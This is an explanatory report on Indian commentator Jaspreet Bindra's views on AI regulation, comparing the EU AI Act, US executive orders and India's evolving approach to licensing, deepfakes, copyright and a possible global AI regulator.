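# Jaspreet Bindra on AI regulation: the EU, the United States and India

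## Who is Jaspreet Bindra, and what rules has he been commenting on?

Jaspreet Bindra is an Indian technology columnist, author and businessman who has commented since 2023 on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). He came to the subject after a career in corporate management and a master's degree in AI ethics, and he now runs a company that teaches people to use AI. Governments have rewritten much of the relevant law since he began commenting. The European Union passed a comprehensive AI law and then postponed its most demanding part. In the United States, President Trump cancelled his predecessor's AI order and has signed several of his own. India still has no AI law. Its government saw no need for one as late as December 2025, but its technology minister now wants one.

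### Career and business interests

Bindra is a chemical engineer with an MBA. He was a general manager in the Tata Group, as a member of its selective Tata Administrative Services, and was on the founding team of Baazee.com, an online marketplace that became eBay India. He was later a regional director at Microsoft India and group chief digital officer of the Mahindra Group, another large Indian conglomerate. This account comes from *AI Literacy and the Future of Work in India* (Ranjan and Bindra, 2026), a podcast by the think tank Carnegie India. A speaker's *Profile* (2023) dates his corporate career to 1994–2017.

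His first book, *The Tech Whisperer* (2019), explained emerging technologies to business leaders. He then took a master's in AI ethics and society at Cambridge, finishing by the end of June 2023. According to NIIT's *Speaker* page, he writes a fortnightly column on future technology for Mint, an Indian business newspaper, and teaches at Ashoka University. He also advises companies. His literary agent's page, Suitable Agency's *Jaspreet Bindra*, lists current posts at Thoughtworks India, Inflexion Group and Ionic Wealth, and past ones at PwC and Mahindra.

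Most of his current work concerns what he calls AI literacy, a general ability to work with AI across tools rather than in one product. In September 2024 he and Anuj Magazine, a specialist in AI and cybersecurity, launched AI&Beyond to teach it, as Bizz Buzz's *Tech Veteran Jaspreet Bindra launches ‘AI&Beyond’* (2024) reported. The two also wrote *Winning with AI* (2025), a guide to the same skills. The company sells training to businesses, largely through boot camps of four or five hours tailored to each client. Bindra gives the example of a personnel manager at a cement company, who gets a different session from someone at a bank.

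The company has also worked for the Indian government. YUVA AI for All is a free national course from the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). IndiaAI's *YUVA AI for ALL Course* page credits Bindra and Magazine as the course's creators, and Bindra says the government asked them to make it. According to News On AIR, the news service of India's public broadcaster, the course takes four and a half hours and the ministry hopes to reach 10 million people with it. In May 2026 Bindra put registrations at close to half a million, about a twentieth of that target.

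MeitY also leads on AI policy, so Bindra comments on a ministry for which his firm has produced teaching material. This is a reason to treat his praise for government AI programmes with some caution. There is more reason for caution when he argues that literacy deserves a larger place in policy, because he earns money from teaching it. His remarks on licensing or deepfakes have no obvious connection with his income.

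### The record of his views

Bindra has said rather little about regulation compared with how much he has published about AI. His fullest statement is an interview from 19 June 2023 in the magazine Business Today, when he was finishing his research at Cambridge. The whole interview, *Regulating AI is not easy, and China might be the only country* (Chaturvedi, 2023), is about how governments could regulate the technology at all.

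Two columns for the same magazine followed, on 12 September 2023 and 11 March 2025. Judging by the summaries on Business Today's *Jaspreet Bindra* page, both concern what India should build, under the name JanAI, more than what it should forbid. An undated Mint podcast, *In conversation with Jaspreet Bindra*, covers the related question of whether generative AI could serve as a public good. *The ethics of AI will prove more important than the technology* (Bindra, 2025), a column of 17 January 2025, closed a three-part series of predictions with the themes of ethics and literacy.

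The most recent substantial source is the Carnegie India podcast of 26 May 2026. Most of it is about jobs and literacy, and regulation comes up mainly in Bindra's answer to the last question, on deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings that pass for real ones) and copyright. Carnegie India warns that the software-generated transcript may contain errors, so quotations from it are slightly less reliable than those from the print interview.

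These texts support only modest claims about Bindra. Chaturvedi describes him as an AI policy expert, but Bindra told Ranjan that he is not a lawyer and, when asked about the government's skills programmes, that he does not follow exactly what it is doing. A fortnightly column also yields about 26 pieces a year, so a topic's absence from these few texts is weak evidence that he has never written about it.

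In June 2023 the EU had not yet adopted its AI Act, and President Biden would not issue his order for another four months. The 2026 podcast appeared one week before Trump signed an order on the review of advanced models, and 16 days before India's technology minister called for an AI law. In both conversations Bindra talks about general types of regulation, such as licences for AI companies or supervision by each industry's existing regulator, and does not discuss the EU Act or any American order by name. The three governments have since chosen among these types, so his arguments can be tested against those choices.

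### The European Union

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its central idea is that the duties on a system should grow with the harm it could do, and EU lawmakers sorted AI uses into tiers accordingly:

- **Prohibited uses.** No one may use AI for purposes such as social scoring, or to manipulate people in ways that cause serious harm.
- **High-risk uses.** These include hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety functions in products such as medical devices. A provider must manage risks, keep records, design for human oversight and assess the system's conformity with the Act before selling it.
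- **Uses that call for disclosure.** People must learn that they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must carry a label.
- **Everything else.** Spam filters and most other everyday software face no significant new duties.

A separate set of obligations applies to general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT.

Fines also rise with the seriousness of the breach. Policy Circle's *EU’s AI Act shows the way; India must move to playbooks* gives the ceilings as 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited uses, 3% for failures in the high-risk tier and 1% for misleading a regulator. The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world if they put a system on the EU market or if people use its output there, so Indian software exporters have to comply too. The Act is also a possible model for India. *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025), from the Indian think tank Observer Research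 Foundation, presents it as a potential template for other states.

The high-risk tier is not yet in operation. Its main duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Companies have not yet had to comply with the Act's heaviest duties, so anyone who cites the EU as proof that broad AI regulation works, or that it fails, is arguing largely from the text of the law.

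### The United States

American federal AI policy has rested mostly on executive orders, which a new president can cancel. Biden signed the first major one on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, and he told agencies to write standards for AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that directed agencies to find and undo measures taken under Biden's order that might hold back American AI.

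His administration then turned against regulation by the states. An order of 11 December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, according to The Next Web (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability without setting up a new federal regulator, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported. In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a national framework, the Great American AI Act. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that no attempt to displace state law would succeed without support from both parties.

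But Trump moved partway back towards oversight of the most advanced models. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called a major shift from his earlier laissez-faire approach. Developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

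All of this is voluntary. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, noted that the order contains no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. Trump had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from technology leaders. By early August the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to a detailed framework, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration does not plan to publish it. Outsiders do not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are, so they have little way to judge how strict the reviews are.

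### India

India has no AI statute, and its government has changed its mind more than once about whether it wants one. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described how the government had swung between hands-off and interventionist positions from 2022 onwards. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". In March 2024 the ministry sent companies a contentious advisory on untested models.

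India's policy settled for a while when MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. The guidelines are non-binding and rely on existing law and voluntary measures. They set out seven principles and make recommendations in six areas of governance. Mint's *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) welcomed them as a pragmatic step whose results would show whether India needs a dedicated bill. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that on 19 December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that current laws and industry regulators could regulate AI and that a single law across sectors was unnecessary at that stage.

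This approach does produce rules. In February 2026 the government used its existing IT rules to tighten platforms' duties on deepfakes. In June the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published draft guidance on how banks and other lenders should manage the risks of their models, including AI systems. But the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, one of the laws the government relies on, will not take full effect until 13 May 2027, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026).

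The government's position began to change in mid-2026. On 11 June the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in an interview that India needs a new law for AI because the Information Technology Act dates from 2000, when the technology was very different. Nadkarni thought the new provisions might become part of a planned overhaul of that Act. On 3 July the ministry's most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that existing provisions had been adequate so far but that the time had probably come to look at separate legislation, though he declined to say when a law might emerge, as The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported.

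On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days as the basis for regulation. He holds that a law by itself cannot regulate AI, and he wants a "techno-legal" approach that pairs legal rules with technical solutions and gives industry a large part in carrying them out (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). On 23 October he repeated that AI's risks now justify a law, but gave the timing only as "the coming weeks". The paper missed its early November deadline and was still delayed on 6 December, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason (Hindustan Times, 2026, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*). The ministry has not yet published any proposed obligations, so India could still get one broad AI law, a revised IT Act or something narrower.

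## How does he compare the ways countries could regulate AI?

In June 2023 Bindra described three ways to regulate AI and found fault with all of them. Governments could license AI companies, leave AI to the existing regulator of each industry, or set up a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He had argued for the global body in his research at Cambridge, but doubted that countries would ever agree on one. His remarks to Chaturvedi explain his reasons in only a few sentences per option, without the detail a lawmaker would need.

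### Licensing

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had proposed licensing to a US Senate committee a month earlier. Bindra explained that a company that wanted to produce generative AI would buy a licence, bid for one or receive one from a regulator. The licence would set out what the company could and could not do, and the regulator would withdraw it if the company broke those terms.

Bindra objected that licences would "favour the incumbents". He thought OpenAI and others already in the market would get licences while newer companies would struggle, but he added that he did not know whether licensing was the right thing. Other Indian commentators were also suspicious. Two months later Pai (2023), in *How To Govern The AI Industry Must Be Accorded High Priority*, compared the big AI companies to the established telecoms operators of 20 years before. He suspected that the AI companies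 also wanted regulation to shut out new entrants.

Altman's proposal was narrower than Bindra described. Wheeler (2023), a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, quoted Altman as asking for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". A startup that adapts someone else's model would probably fall below that scale and need no permission. Companies above it already spend so much on chips and staff that an application would add little to their costs. This answers much of Bindra's objection, but a newcomer that wants to compete directly with OpenAI must eventually cross the threshold and get approval under standards that the incumbents have probably helped to write.

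India came close to licensing AI less than nine months after the interview. On 1 March 2024 MeitY issued an advisory telling platforms to get its permission before deploying untested AI models. Experts warned that this would stifle startups, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Three days later the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on X that only large platforms needed permission and startups did not, Deccan Herald reported. This was in effect a size threshold, but the ministry had not defined a "significant" platform. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory without the permission requirement.

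The requirement lasted two weeks, too short a time to show whether it would have helped incumbents. But the reaction suggests that Bindra's worry was common in India, and that a minister's assurance on social media does little to settle it. The rule has to include the threshold and define it clearly enough for a company to check before it builds anything.

Registration is a lighter alternative. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (July 2023) that governments start by collecting basic information about large models, so that the public could know who might be responsible for their benefits and risks. Registering is a small burden for a newcomer, but a register alone does not stop anyone from releasing an unsafe model.

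### Sector regulation

Under sector regulation, the healthcare regulator would supervise AI in hospitals, the education regulator in schools, and so on. Bindra called this approach "too scattered" and did not elaborate. One reason to agree with him is that the same general-purpose model may draft a doctor's notes, mark a student's essay and answer a bank's customers. If it tends to invent facts, three regulators will encounter the same fault separately, and none of them supervises the company that could fix it. Some harms also fall outside any industry, such as a deepfake that strangers share on a messaging app.

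The best argument for sector regulators is that they know their fields. A central bank understands how lending goes wrong, has access to banks' records and can punish banks, whereas a new AI agency would have to acquire this knowledge, access and power. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, found that the Reserve Bank of India and the telecoms regulator, among others, were already setting out the risks of AI in their own sectors.

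A later remark by Bindra is some evidence that these regulators have real power. In 2026 he told Ranjan that banks, insurers and other financial companies were very interested in AI but "hampered by regulation". He did not name a rule, so the remark is hard to check. If he is right, financial regulators were holding back AI in India before the country had any AI law, so scattered regulation can be quite strict in places. The greater danger may be that it is uneven, with tight control in finance and very little in fields where the regulator is weak or has no interest in AI.

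The EU chose an approach that was not among Bindra's three, a single AI Act for all sectors. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, call it the first omnibus AI regulation in the world and trace its structure to Europe's product-safety rules. Under product-safety law, any company may enter the market if its particular product is found fit to sell. This avoids some of the problem with licences, and having a single set of rules makes regulation less scattered. The drawback is an Act that Kaminski and Selbst describe as long and complicated.

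No known text by Bindra discusses the EU AI Act or the American executive orders. In the months around Trump's cancellation of Biden's order, Bindra (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky about the Chinese company DeepSeek, AI agents and jobs.

### China's ability to regulate

China was the only country Bindra singled out in the interview. He said that only China has "the vision, experience and expertise" needed to regulate AI, because its government had already regulated the internet. Chaturvedi added that China blocks online content it considers unsuitable and monitors individuals' access.

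This claim is about a government's ability to make companies obey, which does not guarantee that its rules serve its citizens well. Bindra did not say in the interview that China's rules were good or that India should copy them.

The claim was partly right about China's ability to regulate AI. China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes, which Chinese law calls "deep synthesis". The Centre for WTO Studies, an Indian trade-policy institute, covered both in a July 2025 brief. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, two months after the interview and a year before the EU Act entered into force. They restrict chatbots from producing false or harmful content, including anything related to the "subversion of state power", according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But the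 same paper found that the rules were a heavy burden on companies, and that by early 2024 officials had relaxed some of the rules and their enforcement for fear of holding back the industry.

Bindra's word "only" was wrong even at the time, because the European Parliament had voted for its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023, five days before Business Today published the interview. The EU already had a vision for AI regulation, and it later showed the expertise to turn that vision into a law much broader than anything China had passed. It has less experience, because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. China has been enforcing binding AI rules for years, so the part of Bindra's claim about experience has held up best.

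The quality of the rules depends on what they are for. The European Commission says the AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, along with democracy and the rule of law. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, China's main motive is control over information. Cohen-Hadria, a digital lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), thought that respect for citizens set European regulation apart from both Chinese and American regulation. The legal scholar Anu Bradford similarly told The American Bazaar in May 2026 that China's model is efficient and centralised but deeply entwined with censorship, and that it does not strengthen democratic institutions. The experience that Bindra admired comes from running that censorship, so a democracy such as India could not easily borrow it.

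### A global regulator

Bindra also told Chaturvedi that national rules "won't matter", because AI crosses borders. This fits poorly with his remark about China, since being good at national regulation matters little if such regulation achieves nothing. He has a point about borders, since people can download a model that a company released abroad even if their own government objects. But he overstated it, because a national or regional law can also affect companies far outside its borders when they need the market, as the EU Act does with Indian software exporters.

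He preferred a body like the IAEA, which the United Nations helped to set up in 1957. The agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A government declares what material it has and where, and inspectors visit the sites, take measurements and compare the results with the declaration. They also leave cameras and seals at the sites. If the figures do not match, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council. An AI version might ask governments or companies to declare their largest training runs and then send inspectors to the data centres.

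Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had proposed something like this in spring 2023, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Their "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" would have covered only the most capable systems. Its narrower scope might make it easier to agree on than the "single regulation for AI" whose prospects Bindra doubted.

AI is much harder to inspect than nuclear material. Plutonium is scarce and radioactive, and the IAEA has a definite threshold, treating about 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. A trained model is a computer file that someone can copy in minutes and hide on ordinary disks. An inspector who finds it cannot tell what it can do just by examining the file, and tests can miss dangerous abilities. Data centres are similarly hard to inspect because people can use the same building to train a weather model one month and a hacking tool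 the next.

The best reply is to count the chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few countries make those chips or develop the most advanced systems. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing a large new training run, though they would almost certainly miss a copied model.

The nuclear system also has a political flaw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for much of the IAEA's inspection work, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the inspectors mainly check countries that have none. India refused to join and built its own weapons. An AI regulator designed the same way would have the least power over the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

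Bindra was pessimistic because the superpowers are "extremely divided up". The IAEA's history partly counters this, because the United States and the Soviet Union both backed it during the Cold War. Enemies can agree on inspections when they fear the same thing, but Bhide (2025), co-founder of the Kubernein Initiative, an Indian advisory firm, argued that countries felt little collective urgency about AI and that nothing comparable to nuclear tension was pushing them to cooperate.

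### Have the great powers come closer to agreement?

The idea of one global regulator lost support soon after the interview. In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment paper reported that the search for a single institution had faded because AI raised too many different problems and the geopolitics were too complicated. It predicted a "regime complex" instead, a collection of overlapping bodies with none in charge. Such a system can start without a treaty, and small groups of willing countries can move ahead, but it leaves gaps, and a country that dislikes one body can turn to another. Another Carnegie Endowment article from that month proposed a global compact with a neutral body to write common standards. This would still require less of governments than inspections would.

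The UN has since moved in roughly this direction. The General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI, open to every country, and a 40-member scientific panel, neither of which is a regulator. The panel deals only with the science and leaves policy to the Dialogue, according to Ease My Prep's *An expert member of the world's first global scientific body on AI* (2026), a summary of an Indian Express article.

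Relations between governments gave little reason to expect more. The Paris AI summit of February 2025 was supposed to build consensus on safety but exposed "deep fractures", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Aneja (2026) concluded in *Aligning AI with the Public Interest* that geopolitical anxiety, economic competition and corporate influence had overpowered the will to regulate during 2025. Even allies like the United States and the EU were competing for AI investment instead of cooperating on the risks of AI, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*.

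Some observers are more hopeful. Singh (2026), in *Global cooperation on AI governance under way*, argued that talk of a two-country race makes the situation look bleaker than it is. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) noted that countries outside the US-China contest are building their own ways of governing AI. This cooperation may be useful, but it does not answer Bindra's objection, which was about the superpowers.

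The mood did change in autumn 2026, and the urgency that Bhide found lacking a year earlier may be starting to appear. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in advanced AI development, and OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk supported him. The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026) reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought governments might be near a turning point on regulation. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), the writer Sebastian Mallaby urged governments to regulate soon and discussed how to approach China about safety.

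Three and a half years on, Bindra's doubt about a global AI regulator looks justified, as none exists yet. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, plans to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a "new global code" for AI. But Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, noted that no country yet has a law specifically on superintelligence, and Burnham's AI minister saw no need for a British one. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so agreement there would be an advance on 2023. It would still fall well short of the body Bindra had in mind, because the G20 has no inspectors and cannot bind its members.

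## What does he think India should regulate, and what should it leave alone?

Bindra thinks India should write strict rules against deepfakes and give up on one law for all of AI. He said so at the end of the May 2026 podcast, when Ranjan asked whether AI literacy would help with deepfakes and copyright. He argued in Ranjan and Bindra that an omnibus law "will never be possible", so India should "at least pick up known evils like deepfakes" and create "exemplary regulation" around them. He also wants a public education campaign like "smoking kills", and software that detects fakes. He expects less from the software, because people will respond to better detectors by making better deepfakes.

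He did not list what India should leave alone. His phrase "at least" suggests he was setting priorities more than opposing other regulation. Deepfakes were the only known evil he named. On copyright, he predicted how the disputes would end but did not ask for a new law.

Bindra told Ranjan that he had "always advocated" this approach, but it is hard to find in his 2023 interview with Chaturvedi. He said then that national rules would not matter because AI crosses borders, and a deepfake law for India would be a national rule. He also objected that regulation by industry was too scattered, and a separate law for each known evil could be scattered too. He has not explained the change. One possible reason is that deepfakes are easier to handle nationally than AI models, since the victim and the audience are often in the same country and the big platforms want to keep their Indian users.

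Bindra counts something as a known evil if everyone agrees it is bad. Fake nudes and fraud qualify, but deepfakes as a whole do not. Indian parties paid for AI versions of dead leaders in the 2024 election, according to DGAP, a German foreign-policy think tank. Policy Circle's *Deepfake regulation must not chill free speech* argues that the rules must separate fraud and harassment from satire. A deepfake law would therefore have to define which uses are harmful, and people agree much less about that.

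### Which laws already cover deepfakes?

Bindra said he believed India punishes deepfakes under the Copyright Act, but added that he is not a lawyer. He was mostly wrong, as the government relies on the Information Technology (IT) Act of 2000 and the criminal code. In November 2024 Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, answered a question about deepfakes in the Rajya Sabha (2024) by citing the IT Act's penalties for identity theft (section 66C), cheating by impersonation (66D) and violation of privacy (66E).

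The government also cites two sections of the criminal code in a statement in Digital Terminal's *India’s Cyber Defences Ready to Counter Deepfakes and Digital Threats*. Section 353 covers false statements that can cause public mischief or fear, and section 111 covers organised crime. The government calls these laws technology-neutral, meaning they apply whether or not someone used AI.

When celebrities complain about the use of their face or voice, Indian courts have drawn on three areas of law, according to the intellectual-property firm BananaIP: the constitutional right to privacy, the trademark remedy against people who trade on another's reputation, and moral rights under copyright law, which let creators object to distortions of their work. But copyright is of little use to most victims, because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer, not the person in it.

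Denmark has proposed amending its copyright law so that people can stop others from sharing realistic digital copies of them, with protection lasting up to 50 years after death. Takshashila Institution's *Do deepfakes need separate regulations* (2025) calls the idea interesting but says it might not work in practice.

Bindra also said that exemplary regulation of deepfakes "does not exist" in India. This was out of date as far as platforms are concerned. On 10 February 2026, three months before the podcast, MeitY amended its rules under the IT Act to cover "synthetically generated information", and the changes took effect ten days later, as Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026) reported. Platforms must now see that synthetic material carries a label and data about its origin, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI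 and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. They also have much less time to act on complaints. Chambers and Partners' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* compares the old and new deadlines:

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A reasoned notice from an authorised government officer | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, impersonation or a sexual deepfake | 24 hours | 2 hours |
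| A complaint about other listed unlawful or harmful content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Two hours is a strict deadline. A platform with so little time to judge a video will be tempted to delete it first, which could remove satire along with fraud. The Takshashila Institution complained that the draft rules told large platforms to take "reasonable" technical measures without making clear what was reasonable. MeitY also seems to have worked in some haste. Sixteen days after publishing the rules, it issued a correction, *Corrigenda* (2026), because at least two passages had cited the code of criminal procedure but left out the criminal code.

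Bindra's complaint is fairer about the people who make deepfakes. The new duties fall on platforms, while makers still face only the general offences, and cybercrime cases in India move slowly and seldom end in conviction. CyberPeace's *How Should Deepfakes Be Regulated in India?* discusses a deepfake bill that an individual member introduced in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, but bills from individual members hardly ever become law. Victims still go to court. Nadkarni reported that the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of deepfakes of Raghav Chadha, a member of the Rajya Sabha, on 1 July 2026, more than four months after the new deadlines took effect.

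### Did deepfakes change votes in 2024?

Although he wants strict rules, Bindra thinks people sometimes exaggerate what deepfakes can do. He told Ranjan that India's 2024 general election brought "a volley of deepfakes", but that multiple surveys afterwards showed they had not really changed voters' minds. He credited human judgement, but said the fakes may also not have been convincing enough yet.

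He named none of the surveys, so a listener cannot check their samples or questions. Surveys are also a weak way to settle the matter, because a voter who believed a fake may never have learned it was fake, and few people like to admit being fooled. A better test would be to show a fake to some voters but not others and compare their opinions.

The spending figures fit his view. According to DGAP, parties spent about $16 billion on the election, of which an estimated $50 million, or about 0.3%, went on AI-generated material. The journalist Nilesh Christopher, who covered the subject closely, said in New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* (2024) that it was a year of AI experiments and not yet an "AI election". But the $50 million covers only content that the parties authorised. An anonymous supporter can make a deceptive clip for almost nothing, so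 budgets are a poor guide to the amount of deception.

The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during Elections* (2024) takes the opposite view. It calls deepfakes a potent means of shaping perceptions in the 2024 election, and notes that campaigners often used cloned voices and AI images to influence voters' decisions. This shows what the campaigners intended, but neither the Forum's account nor Bindra's remark gives a measured effect on votes. His claim is plausible for 2024, but it should not reassure anyone about the next general election, since it depends partly on the fakes being crude.

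India's Election Commission already requires political parties to take down deepfake posts within three hours during the official campaign period, according to NeGD, the government's e-governance division. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* finds many of the Commission's measures reasonable on paper but points to allegations that the Commission favours the ruling party. The three-hour rule will do little for trust in elections if the opposition suspects that officials apply it only to one side.

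The case for strict rules also rests on harms unrelated to elections. SCC Online's *Human-centric AI legislative framework in India* (2026) lists fraud and child sexual abuse material among the crimes that AI now makes easier. It adds that the harm may be greater in a collectivist society like India's, where a victim's community may shun them. A fake nude, for example, can lead to such shunning.

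### Copyright

Bindra considers copyright a real problem too, but he described it as partly an economic dispute over who gets paid when AI companies use other people's work. He told Ranjan that technology was going to "win" and that he did not know how anyone could stop it. He expected large AI companies to sign revenue-sharing agreements with big content creators, and AI models to cite their sources more often. He thought the result would be a compromise that pleased neither side but improved on the present one-sided arrangement.

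The part about payment was already coming true. Internet Governance Project's *The significance of ANI versus OpenAI* (2024) noted that some publishers, such as The Atlantic, were licensing their content to AI companies, while others, such as The New York Times, had sued. The Indian news agency ANI had also sued OpenAI. Lawsuits can also lead to payment. The economist Zorina Khan wrote in *Grand Theft AI?* (2025) that she had received notice that she could claim part of a $1.5 billion class-action payout. Such a payout compensates authors for past use but does not give them a share of future revenue.

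His forecast leaves out most of the people Ranjan had asked about. A big publisher has lawyers and an archive worth licensing, but an illustrator whose style a model can imitate has little to bargain with. Citation helps such people even less, because it doesn't pay them. A chatbot can link to a web page it has just looked up, but what it learned in training comes from a vast number of works at once, and it usually cannot trace a sentence or an image back to any of them.

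According to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), it is still unclear whether a company may train a model on copyrighted work in India. If the courts allow such training freely, Indian creators will have little leverage to demand the deals that Bindra expects.

### A narrow ban inside a broad law

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, targets one known evil, as Bindra recommends. But the EU put the ban in the AI Act, the kind of law he calls impossible, through the Digital Omnibus amendment.

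Some of this history supports Bindra. The original Act was meant to cover AI in general, yet for deepfakes it required little more than a label. LSE International Development's *The deepfake blindspot in AI governance* (2025) criticised EU law for treating deepfakes largely as a problem of disclosure and platform moderation. A label does not help a woman whose colleagues are passing around a fake nude of her. Dealing with that harm took a specific amendment, which also postponed the Act's high-risk duties, so the narrow rule is in force before the broad ones.

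On the other hand, the EU could add the ban quickly because it already had a general law, the AI Act, with a list of prohibited uses, heavy fines and power over foreign companies that serve the European market. A country that writes a separate law for each harm has to decide the penalties, the regulator and the law's reach abroad each time. India partly avoids this by basing its deepfake rules on the IT Act, but that Act is 26 years old and mostly gives the ministry power over platforms.

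Bindra's "never" is too strong. The AI Act is not meant to capture everything, since it leaves most everyday software alone, and its prohibited tier is a list of known evils. It is still unclear whether the rest of the Act will work.

His approach is weak because it deals only with harms people have already noticed. Everyone can see what is wrong with a fake nude, but a person whom a hiring program rejects because of her surname or district may never learn the reason, so she can't campaign against it. Bindra told Ranjan that surveys show Indians are among the least concerned in the world about AI ethics. If so, the public will be slow to recognise such harms, and a government that waits for agreement may wait a long time. The EU's high-risk tier would make companies look for these problems before selling a system.

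### The March 2024 advisory

India's own attempt at quick regulation began with an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024 someone asked it whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. According to Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, it replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) links the row that followed to the advisory the IT ministry then issued.

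The advisory of 1 March required platforms to get MeitY's "explicit permission" for untested AI, label untested models, and make sure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, pointed out that the wording covered AI models, generative AI and "software(s) or algorithm(s)", and called the advisory a rushed attempt at regulation. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the ministry demanded immediate compliance.

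On 4 March, the day he exempted startups, the junior minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar also warned that platforms whose systems produced unlawful content could face criminal liability and lose their safe harbour, the legal protection they have for what users post. King Stubb & Kasiva's *MeitY Issues AI Advisory for Large Platforms* (2024) reports that he suggested platforms could reduce this risk by asking for permission first. Permission now looked more like insurance that a company could forgo if it accepted the legal risk.

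The ministry dropped the permission requirement on 15 March, presumably because of industry's concerns, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). Under the replacement advisory, platforms were still expected to watermark deepfakes and make it possible to trace anyone who altered the mark, according to The Wire's *India Needs a Law to Govern Generative AI*. The same article notes that advisories lack the force of statutes or formal rules, so it was uncertain how much of this the ministry could enforce.

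Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, read the reversal as a sign of agility. It was fast, but a short consultation beforehand would probably have raised the same objections without leaving companies to guess for two weeks what they were allowed to release. The episode also shows that starting from a specific harm does not guarantee a targeted rule, since the ministry was reacting to a narrow problem and produced a text that could apply to almost any software.

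Bindra is not known to have commented on the advisory. He had objected to licensing nine months earlier, but it is unclear what he thought of this version of it.

### Do guardrails hold back innovation?

Bindra thinks regulation sometimes keeps companies from using AI, and his one example is banks and insurers.

Judging by the rest of the conversation, regulation seems to be a lesser obstacle to AI adoption. Bindra called adoption "abysmally low" across the companies he visits, most of which are presumably not banks. He said people feel overwhelmed by the hype and will not pay for the better versions. He thinks the biggest barrier is fear, including fear of deepfakes and of losing personal data. If he is right, good rules on deepfakes and data could speed up adoption by giving people less to fear. He did not draw that conclusion himself, but it fits his call for strict deepfake rules.

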